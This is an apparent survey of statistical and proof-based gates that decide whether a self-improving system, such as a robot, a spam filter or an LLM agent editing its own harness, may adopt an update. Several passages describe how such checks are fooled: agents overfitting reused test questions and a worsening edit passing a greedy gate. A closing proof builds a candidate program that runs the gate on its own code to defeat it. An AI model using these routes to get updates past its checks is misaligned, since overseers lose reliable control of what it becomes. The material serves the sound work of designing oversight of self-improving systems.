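Here $m$ is the number of comparisons, $\alpha$ is the permitted error for this update and $n$ is the number of paired trials in each comparison. Since the average is 0, the old skill passes only when $r$ is 0.05 or less. With $m = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.0304$, that requires 4,229 paired trials per comparison. Each paired trial uses two robots, so three comparisons require 25,374 attempts, more than the largest budget in the experiment.

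The number is so high because the width of the Hoeffding interval depends on the range of possible results, −1 to 1, and not on how the trials turned out. The interval has to remain valid even if the candidate and the reference disagree on every trial, with wins and losses roughly balanced, which would make the average vary widely by chance. Thousands of trials without a disagreement are strong evidence against that possibility, but the interval is still as wide as it would be for any other results from the same number of trials.

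The alternative is to count wins and losses separately. If $p_+$ is the true rate at which the candidate alone succeeds and $p_-$ the rate at which the reference alone does, the difference between them is $p_+ - p_-$. Ma and Wu bound each rate with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions dating from 1934. When there are no losses in $n$ trials, the highest loss rate still compatible with the results is the one that solves $(1-p)^n = \beta$, where $\beta$ is the error allowed for one bound. Each comparison has four bounds, so $\beta = \alpha/12$, or about 0.25%. The old skill passes when

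$$n \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln 0.95},$$

which gives 117 trials. Put differently, a candidate that really did lose 5% of the time would have only about a 0.25% chance of getting through 117 trials without a loss.

The gap widens as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 roughly quadruples the number of trials required for the Hoeffding interval, to 16,913, but only doubles the number for the paired interval, to 237.

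That advantage depends on the results agreeing. A single loss in 117 trials, with no wins, raises the upper bound on the loss rate to about 6.8%, so the gate defers. Accepting the skill despite one loss would have taken 161 trials. Ma and Wu also include a third method, the empirical Bernstein interval, which narrows when the results vary little and can handle scores other than success or failure. By their formula, this method requires 559 trials for the unchanged skill.

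On a physical robot, these differences determine whether testing is feasible. If each attempt takes a minute, including putting the object back, all three comparisons take a little under 12 hours with the paired method and more than 17 days with the Hoeffding method. Luo and colleagues note that every trial also requires supervision and causes wear.

### Measuring what a gate misses

A gate that accepts no updates can't accept a bad one, but its error rate per accepted update is zero divided by zero, which Ma and Wu leave undefined instead of recording as 0%.

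They add a second measure, the missed-opportunity rate. In each round the proposer offers a pool of candidates. If at least one of them truly meets the rule's standard, the round counts as an opportunity, and the gate misses it by not adopting a candidate that does. The rate is

$$\frac{\text{opportunities in which no acceptable candidate was adopted}}{\text{all opportunities}}.$$

A gate that accepts nothing scores 100%. Counting by round matters because a system can adopt only one candidate at a time. If all four candidates in a pool are acceptable and the gate adopts one, it has missed nothing, but counting the unused acceptable candidates would give it a 75% failure rate.

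### The pushing experiment

Ma and Wu used both measures in their pushing simulation. The robot begins with two tasks and meets eight more one at a time, which differ in how easily the object slides. It succeeds if the object stops within 0.06 units of the target. Running this with 32 random seeds gives the 256 updates. For each update, the proposer offers four candidates. Two train only on the new task, one also trains on stored demonstrations of old tasks, and one adjusts a setting that affects only the new task. An acceptable candidate improves the new task by at least 5 points and lowers no old task by more than 5.

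In one part of the experiment, all the gates evaluated the same stream of updates, and 233 of the 256 rounds contained an acceptable candidate. The budget is the number of attempts a gate may use on each update.

| Gate | Accepted with a budget of 2,000 | Accepted with a budget of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 195 |
| Paired | 81 | 229 |

None of the accepted updates broke the rule. The paired gate missed 152 opportunities with the smaller budget and 4 with the larger one.

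In the other part, each gate's decisions affected what the robot learned next. The table below gives the results for a budget of 2,000. A violation is an adopted update that breaks the rule, and forgetting is the average drop from a task's best success rate to its final one.

| Rule | Adopted | Violations among adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
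| Never update | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Always adopt training on the new task alone | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Always adopt training that replays old tasks | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Adopt on the learned model's prediction | 87.1% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 98.4% | 0.5 |
| Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein gate | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 |
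| Paired gate, candidates chosen without the model | 37.5% | 0% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 0 |

The paired gate made no bad decisions, but the robot still failed two attempts in five. The gate accepted only about three of the eight updates in each run because its budget of attempts was too small for the later ones. By the fourth update, it has six comparisons to make, and 2,000 attempts allow 166 paired trials for each. An unchanged skill needs 185 by then, because the permitted error shrinks with every update and is shared among more comparisons. The gate would therefore have had to defer even a perfect candidate, and the requirement keeps rising after that. An engineer could have calculated this before running any trials.

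The robot that always adopted the replay-trained candidate did better without damaging any old skill. All 15 of its violations were cases in which the new task improved by less than 5 points. In this simulation, the gate protected against a harm that this proposer did not cause, and it blocked most of what the robot could have learned. Adopting a candidate in every round can also miss opportunities. The robot that trained on the new task alone did so and missed 154 of its 155 opportunities, because it kept taking the wrong candidate from the pool.

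The paired gate's perfect record is also uncertain because it rests on 95 adopted updates. Even if these updates were independent, which updates from the same run are not, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3%.

The simulator favours both approaches that did well. Each attempt is a single push described by one number, and the robot always knows which task it faces. One candidate in every pool leaves the old skills unchanged, and the paired gate needs the fewest trials in that case. An update to a large neural network shared by all tasks could change many old results for better or worse, and the paired gate would then need far more evidence. Replay also benefited because the robot could store every demonstration from all ten tasks. Ma and Wu do not claim that their gate is better than replay, and they propose repeating the comparison on LIBERO, a set of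 simulated robot tasks, and then on physical robots.

Researchers repeating the experiment on a physical robot would have to estimate the missed-opportunity rate instead of calculating it exactly. For the paired gate, identifying every acceptable candidate took an average of 1.33 million simulated attempts per run, more than eighty times the number the gate used for its own decisions. On a robot, researchers could test only a sample of the refused candidates, and some of those results would be inconclusive.

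## How errors add up when many updates are judged in turn

A test that wrongly passes 5% of worthless updates is fairly safe to use once, but the mail provider uses its test every night. Suppose that 100 candidates in a row are no better than the filter they would replace, and that the tests are independent. The gate will accept about five of them, and the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

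That chance passes one half after only 14 nights.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 candidates are real improvements and the test passes 80% of those. On average, the gate accepts 8 good filters and 4.5 worthless ones, so more than a third of the filters it accepts are worthless. A greedy gate does far worse because it accepts nearly half of the worthless candidates.

The simplest remedy is to decide how much risk of false acceptance to allow over the whole sequence, called the *error budget*, and divide it among the tests. To keep the total risk over 100 nights to 5%, the provider would allow each test 0.05%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. It requires more evidence for each update, and the provider has to know in advance how many tests it will run. If it doesn't, it can give the $k$-th test a share of

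$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the whole budget. These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the sequence lasts, but they shrink quickly. With a budget of 5%, the tenth update gets 0.045% and the hundredth gets 0.0005%.

### Reusing the same test examples

Sorting 10,000 messages by hand is expensive, so the provider will be tempted to reuse them every night. An engineer who sees which messages tonight's filter misfiled can adjust the training to fix them. Tomorrow's filter will do better on those 10,000 messages, whether or not it does better on other mail. This is called adaptive overfitting. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) warn that a developer may inadvertently fit a model to accidental patterns in the test data. They write about medical software, where good test data are hard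 to collect.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested an AI agent that revised its own harness under a greedy gate. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run, the same 20 questions served both to suggest changes and to test them. The average score on those questions rose by 24.44 points. On 100 other questions, it rose by 5.06 points after the first round, but by round ten it had fallen to 2.15 points below its starting level.

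One of the accepted changes saved the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The agent got that question right the next time, but the system also retrieved the saved note for another question containing the word "album". Retrieving a note meant the agent could read fewer Wikipedia paragraphs, so on a test question about who had formed a South Korean boy group, it no longer received the paragraph with the evidence. The change lowered the score on 13 of the new questions and raised it on none.

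One defence is to limit what the developer learns from each test. Feng and colleagues study a gate that reveals only whether it approved the candidate update. The developer's next candidate can then depend only on the earlier approvals and refusals. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates and four possible third candidates, which makes $2^T - 1$ possible candidates over $T$ rounds. Dividing the error budget among all of them protects against any strategy the developer might follow, even though only $T$ of them will be tested.

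Ten rounds therefore require 1,023 shares. With Hoeffding's inequality, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shares, so ten rounds on the same data take roughly 3.3 times as many examples as a single test, and a hundred rounds take about 24 times as many. Feng and colleagues reduce the data needed by passing an approved update's share of the budget to later tests and by accounting for how much successive versions resemble each other. In their experiments, this procedure approved substantially more good updates than equal shares did, while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

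### Testing by betting

Errors can also build up within the test of a single update. If the provider tests a filter on 100 messages, gets an inconclusive result and keeps adding messages until the filter passes, each new check gives a bad filter another chance to pass by luck. Testing by betting allows a gate to check the evidence any number of times without exceeding the permitted error rate.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies the method to agents that edit their own prompts. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and ignores every problem that both solve or both fail. Each remaining problem is a win for the candidate or a loss. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of it on a win each time:

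$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1.5\,W & \text{after a win} \\ 0.5\,W & \text{after a loss.} \end{cases}$$

It accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the incumbent if the problems run out first. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so the candidate needs eight wins if it never loses and ten if it loses once.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. When they are equally likely, the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the bet is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. If more than 1 in 20 such games reached a wealth of 20, a player who always stopped at that point would average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the gate checks the results. Statisticians call the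 wealth in such a game an *e-value*. A high e-value is evidence against the claim that the candidate is no better.

In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, an agent that writes programs received a new instruction to stop once its program passed the first example in the task. On 40 validation problems, four scores improved, two got worse and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 new problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. By contrast, under PACE's rule, the four wins and two losses in validation give a final wealth of about 1.27, and no ordering of those results takes it above 5.1.

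ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the one large improvement available. The gate's decisions were based on the models' answers to 40 school mathematics problems, and 120 other problems were used to check those decisions afterwards. Over five runs for each of the two larger models, the greedy gate accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of the accepted edits brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the one real improvement in each run, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

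In the second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. For each model, PACE accepted at most one edit across three runs.

These results support using a statistical test more clearly than they support betting in particular. In the first experiment, a paired test with a fixed sample size accepted the same single improvement and did equally well. That improvement was also very large, at least 57 points of accuracy. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14. The greedy gate gained all 18, although 17% of its edits brought no improvement.

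Betting half the wealth also makes PACE poor at detecting small improvements. A win followed by a loss multiplies the wealth by 0.75, so the wealth shrinks even when wins and losses are equal. In the long run, it grows only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the problems on which the two versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but its wealth will usually shrink as it is tested on more problems. A smaller bet would solve this but slow the acceptance of large improvements.

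The 5% limit applies to each worthless candidate separately, so 100 of them may produce five false acceptances. The limit also holds only if the candidate has no unfair advantage on the test problems. A prompt written to fix those same 40 problems can often win without being better on other problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that its proof does not cover this effect of reuse and relies on experiments to show that the effect is small.

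### Three promises about a long run

| Gate | What it limits |
|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting any one candidate that is no improvement |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of accepting even one such candidate during the whole run |
| TRUST | The average share of accepted updates that are worse by at least a set margin |

The second promise suits updates that could do permanent damage, since a single false acceptance breaks it. The third allows a few mistakes among many improvements, which may be tolerable when updates are easy to reverse. If every candidate is bad, though, both promises limit the chance of accepting any update. Any acceptance then makes the share of bad updates among accepted updates 100%, so limiting the average share to 5% means limiting the chance of any acceptance to 5%.

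Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that provides the second guarantee. It is named after a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change useful, but it uses a statistical test instead of a proof. Before each test, the gate reserves a share of the error budget, which it doesn't get back if the candidate fails or the test crashes. Restarting the system must not reset the count of shares used, or the provider could get a new budget by rebooting its server. The guarantee holds because the shares never add up to more than the total budget. Ma and Wu's robot gate provides the same kind of guarantee, so it needed more trials with every update.

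If the $k$th update gets a share of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ and the total error budget $\delta$ is 5%, the first update would need a wealth of 40 under PACE's bets, or ten straight wins. The tenth would need 2,200, or 19 straight wins, and the hundredth would need 31 straight wins. A clearly better candidate can reach these levels, but a slightly better one usually can't. Wu and colleagues calculated how often one of their betting tests would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, given at most 512 comparisons. It would do so 28.7% of the time at a permitted error of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth update's share. No test using the same data could accept the candidate more than 14.6% of the time at that share.

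Their experiments show that keeping the second promise can take more comparisons than it is worth. In one, a program chose how finely to divide a curve when calculating the area beneath it. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. When the program adopted any change that did better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the shared error budget, none did, and the program ended with 77.7% of its tasks solved instead of 75.8%, but this took 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing every change at 5% without a shared budget also produced no false acceptances, with slightly fewer comparisons. In another version of the task, even the quick comparisons led to no errors, so the full test added comparisons without any benefit.

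Wu and colleagues also simulated updates with noisy effects. With the shared budget, at most 0.2% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when the gate tested each update at 5%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that had no effect, and the system missed more real improvements and ended with lower performance. The stricter guarantee would be more useful where proposers often produce harmful updates that look good.

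Over a long enough run, a fixed error budget can stop learning. Wu and colleagues prove that if the shares have a finite total and the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run. Statisticians call the underlying problem "alpha-death", after the symbol for the permitted error. A provider can avoid it by collecting more evidence for later updates, if it is able to.

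### TRUST and the share of bad updates

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, starts with an error budget of 30% for a run of 30 rounds. By default it spends one percentage point in each round, and the permitted error for round $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = 0.01 \times (R + 1),$$

where $R$ is the number of updates accepted so far. The first acceptance therefore requires a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the requirement falls to 20. The rule can relax because one more bad update changes the overall share less when the gate has already accepted several others. A language model reads each candidate before the test and moves part of the budget towards the promising ones. If it judges badly, the gate may miss improvements, but the limit on bad updates still holds because the total budget stays the same.

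TRUST has a margin of 10 points, so it requires evidence only that a candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. With a bet of one half on unused examples, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.61, a loss by 0.5 and a tie by 1.06. A tie is therefore mild evidence that the candidate isn't 10 points worse, whereas PACE ignores ties. TRUST also averages four bets of different sizes, and the smallest lets it detect weaker improvements than PACE can.

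Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three sets of tasks (Wikipedia questions, reading comprehension and programming) with two language models, and ran each combination five times. The next table averages the results over the six pairs of task set and model. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine differ in how they calculate a confidence bound.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted |
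|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST adopted far fewer bad updates than the greedy gate, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher. With five runs per combination, chance could explain that difference, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearer benefit was stability, as its largest drop from an earlier peak score averaged 0.05 points, compared with 4.96 for the greedy gate.

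The gains were large partly because Gao and colleagues had put faults into the starting harness. One fault, on the Wikipedia questions, was an instruction to answer with the first title the agent saw. Repairing a few such faults accounts for much of the possible improvement, which helps explain how TRUST could finish first after accepting only one real improvement in seven.

The comparison also puts the Statistical Gödel Machine at a disadvantage. Each gate could use only 40 examples per round, and with that few, the Hoeffding version needs a measured gain of more than 32 points to pass its first test. Gao and colleagues did not include the betting version that Wu and colleagues also describe. The table counts a run with no acceptances as having 0% bad ones, whereas Ma and Wu would leave the rate undefined.

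TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its measured result. TRUST guarantees that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates will be worse than the incumbent by 10 points or more. The 2.78% in the table includes every accepted update that failed to improve the score on the test questions, even those that made no difference.

### How much optimism TRUST allows for

Each round, TRUST draws 40 examples from a pool of 200 and then returns them. After ten rounds, it has used about 89% of the pool at least once. The proposer also receives feedback from earlier rounds, so later candidates may do better on those examples than on new ones.

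To compensate, TRUST raises the standard of evidence on reused examples by an amount called $\beta$. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to offset the effect of reuse. Setting it to 0.01 assumes that a candidate bad enough to refuse will, on average, score at most 2 points too high on reused examples. If reuse raises scores by more than that, the 30% limit may not hold.

Gao and colleagues offer no way to work out the right value from data. Their experiment with 20 reused questions suggests that 2 points can be too little. After ten rounds, the gain on those questions was almost 27 points larger than the gain on new ones, or about 2.7 points per round. This experiment was a deliberate stress test with a much smaller pool, so it doesn't show that the assumption failed in the main experiment.

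Raising $\beta$ for safety quickly reduces the gain. On the Wikipedia questions with one of the models, setting $\beta$ to 0.01 gave a gain of 11.58 points, but 10% of accepted updates brought no improvement. At 0.03, all accepted updates brought some improvement, but the gain fell to 7.13 points. At 0.05, the gain was 2.80 points.

Wu and colleagues avoid this assumption by drawing new examples for each test from a fixed pool, but their guarantee is narrower. In a demonstration, they retrained an image classifier from its current version and tested each candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the test, so the gate kept the existing model. Because the draws are new, the result is valid for accuracy on that pool even if some images have appeared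 before. The guarantee doesn't cover images outside the pool, where overfitting would show.

### Losses that are each small enough to pass

A gate can make no statistical errors and still let a system get steadily worse. If the mail provider allows each new filter to raise the share of invoices sent to junk by up to 0.5 percentage points over the last one, 20 updates that all comply with the rule can raise it by 10 points.

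Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". It can arise when each new drug only has to be about as good as the latest approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it could also affect medical software that updates itself. They simulated programs that classify patients as having a condition or not. An update had to improve sensitivity (the share of ill patients a program identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and lower neither by more than 5 points.

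In the first simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, with the measures switching roles each time. Every update therefore offered a real improvement and stayed within the margin, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A gate that required some improvement from every update and compared each candidate with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below their starting levels.

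An alternative is to compare every candidate with the original version. In the second simulation, updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. Once the program was much better than the original, an update could undo most of that progress and still pass. This gate behaved almost like one that approves everything. It had the worst average performance, while the gate that compared candidates with the latest version did best.

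Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. The gate starts with the oldest and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. Because the order is fixed, the comparisons don't have to split the error budget. To avoid alpha-death, the gate limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window (15 rounds in the simulations) and recovers its budget as old tests leave the window. The gate prevented bio-creep in the first simulation.

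A second version of their gate limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. They didn't divide by total approvals because a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. TRUST does divide by all acceptances, and it relaxes its test as they accumulate. With enough examples per round, updates that change nothing would pass, and each one would make it easier for a harmful update to pass later. The share of bad updates would stay within TRUST's limit, but their number could grow. TRUST also compares candidates with the latest version and allows twice the margin used in Feng and colleagues' simulations, so its guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep. Hardly any decline appeared in its 30 rounds, but when Gao and colleagues raised the margin to 15 points on the Wikipedia questions, 58% of accepted updates were no improvement and the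 score fell 5.3 points from its peak.

These simulations used invented models and a patient population that did not change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier error guarantees of this kind require the data to come from the same distribution throughout; spam does not meet that condition.

### When a new version should become the reference

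Ma and Wu construct an example in which comparing every update with the first version can miss a large loss. A robot's success rate on an old task rises from 0.30 to 0.90, then falls to 0.26. The last version passes because it is within 5 percentage points of the first, even though the success rate has dropped 64 points from the second.

The stored references in their robot gate avoid this. After accepting an update, the gate checks the confidence interval it has already calculated for each old task, so it needs no additional trials. If the lower bound is zero or more, the new version becomes the reference for that task. Otherwise the old reference stays, even though the robot now uses the new version.

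The following table adds two small declines to the history and assumes the gate measures every success rate exactly. The margin is 5 points, and the figure in brackets is the reference's success rate.

| Candidate's success rate | Compared with the first version | Compared with the version in use | Compared with a promoted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accept (30%) | Accept (30%) | Accept (30%) |
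| 86% | Accept (30%) | Accept (90%) | Accept (90%) |
| 82% | Accept (30%) | Accept (86%) | Refuse (90%) |
| 26% | Accept (30%) | Refuse (82%) | Refuse (90%) |

With a promoted reference, the robot can lose up to 5 points in total from its reference level. The reference itself never gets worse as long as the confidence intervals are correct and the task stays the same. If the gate instead compares candidates with the version in use, the robot can lose up to 5 points with every update.

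The protection is less complete with real measurements. Suppose a version raises the success rate from 90% to 92%, but the interval for the change runs from −1 to 5 points. The gate accepts the version without promoting it, so a later version can fall to 85%, 7 points below the robot's best, and still pass. A task also loses its protection when the system deletes its reference to free storage. Ma and Wu's simulation did not measure how much promotion helps, because the robot often performed a task almost perfectly as soon as the gate admitted it.

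## Requiring a proof instead of a test score

A statistical test always leaves some chance of accepting a bad update, and keeping the total risk low takes more evidence as updates accumulate. A valid proof has neither drawback, because its conclusion holds whenever its assumptions are true, no matter how many updates came before. The difficulty is finding a statement about the candidate that is both worth proving and possible to prove.

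### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The Statistical Gödel Machine is named after this program. One part of Schmidhuber's program deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs and can rewrite itself too.

The machine starts with a list of axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its surroundings, the cost of each computation, and a measure of success called utility. The search runs many small programs that build proofs line by line. Each new line has to be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has read from its own memory, so an invalid proof cannot arise. The machine changes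 its code when a proof ends in the statement

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

The incumbent stays until then, so the rule is fail-closed. The right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite that the search might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching is better than waiting, which a greedy gate is not designed to show.

Some rewrites would be easy to justify, such as Schmidhuber's example of one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof search. If the machine will run for a long time, the time spent making the change is negligible, and the proof doesn't require the exact utility of making the change or of keeping the old code. Replacing a spam filter would be much harder to justify. To prove that the new filter will beat the old one, the machine would need axioms about what spammers will write. Those axioms could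 be probabilistic, but if they were wrong, a valid proof could still lead to a bad update.

The machine also has to pass up some useful rewrites. In any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, and a real machine will fail to prove others because the proof takes more time or memory than it has.

Time is the main practical obstacle. The search gives each proof-building program a share of the running time, and the share shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the shortest program that finds the proof uses 30 of them. Its share is $10^{-30}$, so the search may take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running that program alone. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need over 30,000 years for each step of the program. Schmidhuber proves that his search is as fast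 as possible apart from constant factors, but those factors include the $10^{30}$ in this example. The machine could in principle speed up its own search, but it would have to find the first proof using the original, slow search.

His paper presents a design and theorems about it, but no working machine. It ends with the question of which theorems engineers should supply at the start, so that the machine doesn't have to derive them all from scratch.

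### A safe distance from the current version

Proofs are far more manageable when they concern a single property and a limited kind of change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a gate called a ball verifier, for a controller that steers a machine around obstacles. Engineers first check the current controller, with parameters $\theta_0$, on a list of routes and record the closest it comes to any obstacle. This distance is the safety margin $m$. They also need the system's maximum sensitivity $L$, known as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far any route can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ if

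$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The proof is that an accepted change can shift a route by at most $L$ times the size of the change, which is less than $m$, so the machine cannot reach an obstacle. If the closest approach $m$ is 30 cm and the sensitivity $L$ is 10 cm per unit, the gate accepts any change smaller than 3 units. The gate measures a distance and needs no test runs.

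The proof covers only the listed routes, and it fails if the true sensitivity is higher than $L$. It doesn't establish that the new controller steers any better. The gate also rejects every larger change, however good. The gate becomes more restrictive as the number of parameters $d$ grows, because changing each parameter by a typical amount $\sigma$ produces a total change of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With 147,456 parameters, a total change of 3 units alters each one by about 0.008.

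The gate measures distance from the version the engineers checked, so small updates can't gradually move the controller past the margin. But the controller also can't move beyond that distance until the engineers check a new version and measure its margin.

### A box of acceptable weights

A similar approach can protect a neural network's accuracy on an old task. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a permitted range for each weight, chosen so that any combination within those ranges meets a stated standard. Together the ranges form a box, which the paper calls a locally invariant domain.

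A box contains infinitely many versions of the network, but a program can check them all at once. Take a tiny spam filter that multiplies two features of a message by two weights, adds the results, and marks the message as spam if the total is positive. Suppose a spam message has the feature values 2 and 1. The first weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between −0.6 and −0.4. The lowest possible total is

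$$2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times (-0.6) = 1.2,$$

so every filter in the box catches this message. Doing the same for each test message gives an accuracy that no filter in the box can fall below. In a network with several layers, the range of outputs from one layer becomes the range of inputs to the next.

The program enlarges the box as far as the required accuracy allows. When training produces a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value, so the gate repairs a candidate update instead of rejecting it. The guarantee holds for any training method and any new data, including data chosen by an attacker. If several old tasks need protection, the weights have to stay where the boxes for all of those tasks overlap.

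Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately promise nothing about the new task, because no guarantee of success could cover data nobody has seen. One of their experiments shows how much the guarantee can limit learning. A small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then two more. With a box computed only from the first pair, its average accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the program used a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights most needed room to change. The size of the box is a poor guide to its usefulness, since most of the room may be in weights the next task doesn't need.

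The guaranteed accuracy applies to the test examples, so a claim about future data needs an allowance for chance. For 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 1.2 percentage points, so a guaranteed 98% on the test messages supports a claim of 96.8% on future mail of the same kind. This calculation requires messages that were not used to train the filter or choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for such held-out examples, although their pseudocode uses the same data set to train the model and compute the box.

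Large networks are also a problem because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, and the excess grows with the network's depth and width. In a deep network, the early layers may get so little room to change that they are effectively frozen. The experiments covered all the weights of the small digit network, but only the last part of a larger image model. For language, they covered a single layer that classified the fixed outputs of commercial models. On hate speech and sentiment, these classifiers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original task and often did about as well on the new one as a standard method with no guarantee. The guarantee applied only to the classifier, not to the language model's behaviour.

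| Method | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Switching now has higher expected utility than waiting | Whether the axioms and the utility measure are right |
| Ball verifier | The new controller avoids obstacles on the listed routes | Any improvement, other routes, and the value of $L$ unless engineers derive it |
| Box of weights | Accuracy on the old task stays above a set level on the test examples | Any learning of the new task, and accuracy if the data change |

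The two narrower methods work best alongside an ordinary test. The mail provider could move each night's weights into the box and then test the resulting filter for improvement. The test has to come second because moving the weights changes the candidate.

### Why no gate can accept exactly the true improvements

An ideal gate would always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* rules out such a gate by constructing a candidate whose behaviour depends on the verdict.

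Call a program good if, when given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. The incumbent $p$ outputs 0, so any good program would be an improvement. Let $V$ be any gate that always reaches a decision. The candidate $q$ runs $V$ to find out what it decides about replacing $p$ with $q$, and then does the opposite of what the decision implies:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ refuses } q. \end{cases}$$

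If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0, and the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1, and the gate has missed a real improvement. This requires $q$ to run the gate on its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

The argument requires a gate that always stops. If $V$ ran forever on $q$, then $q$ would run forever too, and $V$ would never give a wrong verdict. Adding a time limit doesn't exempt a fail-closed gate from the argument, because the gate treats a timeout as a refusal and so always reaches a decision. The candidate can run the gate with the same time limit, wait for the refusal and output 1.

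Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate flipped coins and was wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate, another program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, since such a gate is not purely a program.

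Refusing everything or accepting everything easily achieves one half of the ideal. A gate that demands a proof is more useful than either, but it still misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by generating all valid proofs, but no program can list all the true improvements. To count a candidate as an improvement, a program would have to confirm that the incumbent is not good, and the incumbent may fail by running forever, which no amount of waiting can confirm. The gate's list must therefore omit some improvements, and it must omit infinitely many, because a programmer could add a finite number by hand to complete the list.

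The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges this and adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, an extension to programs that only have to find one improvement among many proposals, and machine-checked proofs of its main theorems. Schmidhuber had already answered an objection based on Rice's theorem by arguing that it concerns infinitely many cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also argued that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it cannot prove.

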